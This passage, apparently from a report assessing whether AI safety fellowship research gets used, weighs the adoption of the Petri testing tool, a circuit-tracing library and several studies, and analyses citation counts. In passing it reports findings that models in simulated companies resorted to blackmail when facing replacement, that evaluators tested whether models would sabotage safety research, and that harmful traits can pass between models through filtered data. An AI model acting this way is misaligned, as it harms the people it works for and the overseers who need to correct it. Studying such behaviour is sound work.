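Petri has the best evidence of use by an outside organization. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute built on it to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. They found the basic version often unrealistic, partly because the model running the test would invent suspiciously convenient tools, so they added their own software that imitates a coding assistant inside an AI company. Asked to compare conversations from the two versions, Claude Sonnet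 4.5 picked the institute's as less like a test 74 percent of the time. This work is stronger evidence of use than a citation, because people can cite a tool they have barely looked at but are unlikely to rebuild part of one unless they need it.

The institute was still using Petri later in the year, for a different purpose. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated a security incident from July. They used an internal version of Petri to simulate the responses of software tools, so that nothing the models did could reach the real internet. Neither report suggests that the institute had to hire one of Petri's developers first.

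The institute has ties to Anthropic, whose models it tests. It used Petri before the public release, and Anthropic thanked Souly for useful discussion of the second version. Anthropic also borrowed the institute's distinction between two reasons a model might suspect a test, namely an unusual task and an unrealistic setting. These contacts probably helped the institute adopt Petri early. But the institute could have built or chosen another tool, and it kept using Petri.

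Anthropic itself uses Petri extensively, but this is weaker evidence of what the fellows changed. Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, includes a section of "external comparisons using Petri". But when Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it had been building similar testing agents for about a year and had already used them to assess Claude 4. Without the fellows, it would almost certainly have continued to test its models in much the same way.

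The fellows' main contribution may therefore have been a version that outsiders could use. That could be very valuable, because the institute would otherwise have had to build its own tool or use another one. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI, so the project no longer depends on the fellows or their mentors.

**Open-source circuit tracing.** Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map the internal steps a language model takes to reach an answer. Anthropic credits its public circuit-tracing library to two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues explain that the existing tools were complex and scattered across several libraries, and that theirs puts the work in one place.

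Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the insides of models without writing code. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a joint project in which researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind repeated and extended the circuit-tracing work. Use had spread beyond one company, but both fellows and both mentors were core contributors to that project, so it isn't a case of unconnected researchers adopting the tool. Some of the teams may also have used the general method with their own code.

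The fellows again contributed mostly by making a method public. Anthropic's researchers had developed it for their own studies, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* praises the company for releasing the tools with the two fellows. An evaluator needs to judge whether Anthropic would have released a library as good, or as soon, if its permanent staff had had to write it.

The fellowship projects on subliminal learning and agentic misalignment produced warnings more than tools. In the subliminal learning study, Anthropic fellows found that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, if a model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists starts to prefer owls too. This happened only when the two models shared a base model, but it also happened with harmful traits and persisted after careful filtering of the data.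 In the agentic misalignment study, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, and models from several developers resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts when they faced replacement or had conflicting goals.

A developer might act on the first finding by refusing to train a model on the output of a misbehaving model with the same base, and on the second by adding similar situations to the tests a model must pass before release. Anthropic names no one who did either in its account of the fellows' work. This is very weak evidence against the findings' influence, because developers have little reason to announce that they changed their training data after reading a warning.

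**Steering Llama 2**, Nina Panickssery's award-winning paper from 2023, is an older example from interpretability. MATS doesn't name anyone who has used the paper's method. It says fellows helped develop the wider field of activation engineering, but that is too vague to pass the first check. The prize shows only that the judges thought highly of the paper. Researchers may well have built on it since, and the evidence would be in the code and experiments of people outside MATS and Anthropic.

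| Output | Documented use | Link between authors and user | Use by a group that hired none of the authors | Would the mentor's team have done it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response | Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 safeguards | First author already at Anthropic | Not established | Probably, in some form |
| Petri | UK institute's evaluations; Anthropic's assessments of Claude | Fellows worked with Anthropic; no sign that the institute hired any | Yes, apparently | Yes for internal tests; unclear for a public tool |
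| Circuit tracing | Joint research by five organizations; Neuronpedia | Fellows took part in the joint research | Probably, with the authors' help | Yes for the method; unclear for the public library |
| Subliminal learning | None named by Anthropic | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Agentic misalignment | None named by Anthropic | Not established | Not established | Not established |
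| Steering Llama 2 | None named by MATS | Anthropic hired the author afterwards | Not established | Not established |

Petri alone refutes the claim that nobody uses what fellows make. It doesn't refute the more careful version of premise 4, that all the uses together are worth less than the improvement in hiring. More than 130 Anthropic fellows have published work from the program, and a list of the best-known results can't show what happened to the rest. But if most of the value comes from a few outputs, an evaluator should expect to find it in the best-known results.

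### Projects that mentors propose

In all six cases, the fellows worked with Anthropic researchers, and mentors at Anthropic pitch the project ideas. Anthropic's later use of the results is therefore poor evidence that fellowships are an independent source of methods.

Suppose a mentor has ten promising ideas but time for only three. Fellows take on four of the others, and the mentor's company ends up using two of the results. The fellows' work is useful because those two methods might otherwise have waited a year or more. But the company already had the ideas and could have hired more staff to test them. This gives the company a good reason to pay for fellows, but it is a weaker reason for a charitable funder who hopes outside programs will come up with methods the companies have missed.

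Mentors also tend to pitch what their own teams need. If half of all mentor-pitched projects were useful to the mentor's company, that might mean only that mentors know what their company wants. It would be more impressive if a rival company adopted a project's method, because the rival had no part in choosing the project.

A mentor who pitches a question may have no idea how to answer it, though, and the fellow may invent the whole approach. Programs could make it easier to judge who came up with the method by recording, at the start of each project, who proposed the question and what the mentor's team had already tried. MATS would be a good place to start because its streams differ so much in how fellows get their projects. If people outside the mentor's organization used six of every 100 projects that fellows proposed, those six would be better evidence of an independent source of methods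 than a much larger number of projects that mentors pitched and their own teams used.

### What publication and citation counts add

Tracing uses one paper at a time is slow, so programs often report publications and citations instead. MATS keeps a record of both for its alumni, which gives these figures per fellow:

| Cohort | Main program only: median papers | Main program only: mean citations | Extension: median papers | Extension: mean citations |
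|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 1 | 41.7 | 1 | 45.9 |
| Summer 2024 | 1 | 33.0 | 3 | 37.8 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2 | 10.3 | 2 | 18.9 |
| Summer 2025 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 0 | 2.2 | none listed | none listed |

The typical fellow has between zero and three papers. A median of zero means only that more than half of the group had published nothing yet, and the fellows from winter 2025–26 had had about six months to publish. Citations take longer, because other researchers have to read a paper, do their own work and publish it. The fall from about 40 citations per fellow to about two is therefore no reason to think fellows' research has become less useful.

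The averages also hide large differences between fellows. In the winter 2025–26 cohort, 75 of the 87 fellows had no publication, so the other 12 must have averaged about 16 citations to bring the mean to 2.2. A single popular paper could account for most of those citations, especially if several fellows co-wrote it.

MATS's citations are similarly uneven across papers. MATS reports more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59, which means that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each and no other paper has more than 59. If there are exactly 220 papers, the other 161 have at most about 9,500 citations between them. The top 59, about a quarter of the papers, therefore have at least half of the citations, and possibly much more.

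The program contributed little to some of those papers. MATS features a 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The paper has 19 authors, and MATS names one, Meg Tong, as its fellow. She may have done much of the work, but a count of citations to MATS papers would include all of this paper's citations regardless of her share.

Even a perfectly fair citation count would measure attention rather than use, because researchers also cite papers to describe the background, compare results or disagree. Singh and Agrawal had a similar problem with patents, where some citations come from patent examiners or reflect lawyers' concerns. They relied on evidence that citations track the flow of knowledge fairly well in large samples. That evidence gives some support to a study of thousands of patents, but not to a judgment about one fellow's paper.

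Citation counts can also miss the most important uses of a paper. Anthropic cited the rapid-response paper in a footnote to a company report, which a citation index may not include. If the index does include it, the footnote counts the same as a passing mention in a student's literature review.

A program could get much better evidence from a small sample. For each of 20 papers, it could pick 25 citing papers at random, remove any with an author from the fellow's team, the mentor's organization or the program, and have someone read how the rest use the work. Suppose that of the 500 citing papers, 150 have such ties, 300 mention the fellow's paper only in passing, 30 compare their results with it, and 20 run its code or build on its method. The last 20, 4 percent of the sample, would be the best candidates for direct influence. Checking all 500 might take a researcher two or three weeks, which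 is little compared with the months each fellow spent on the original work.
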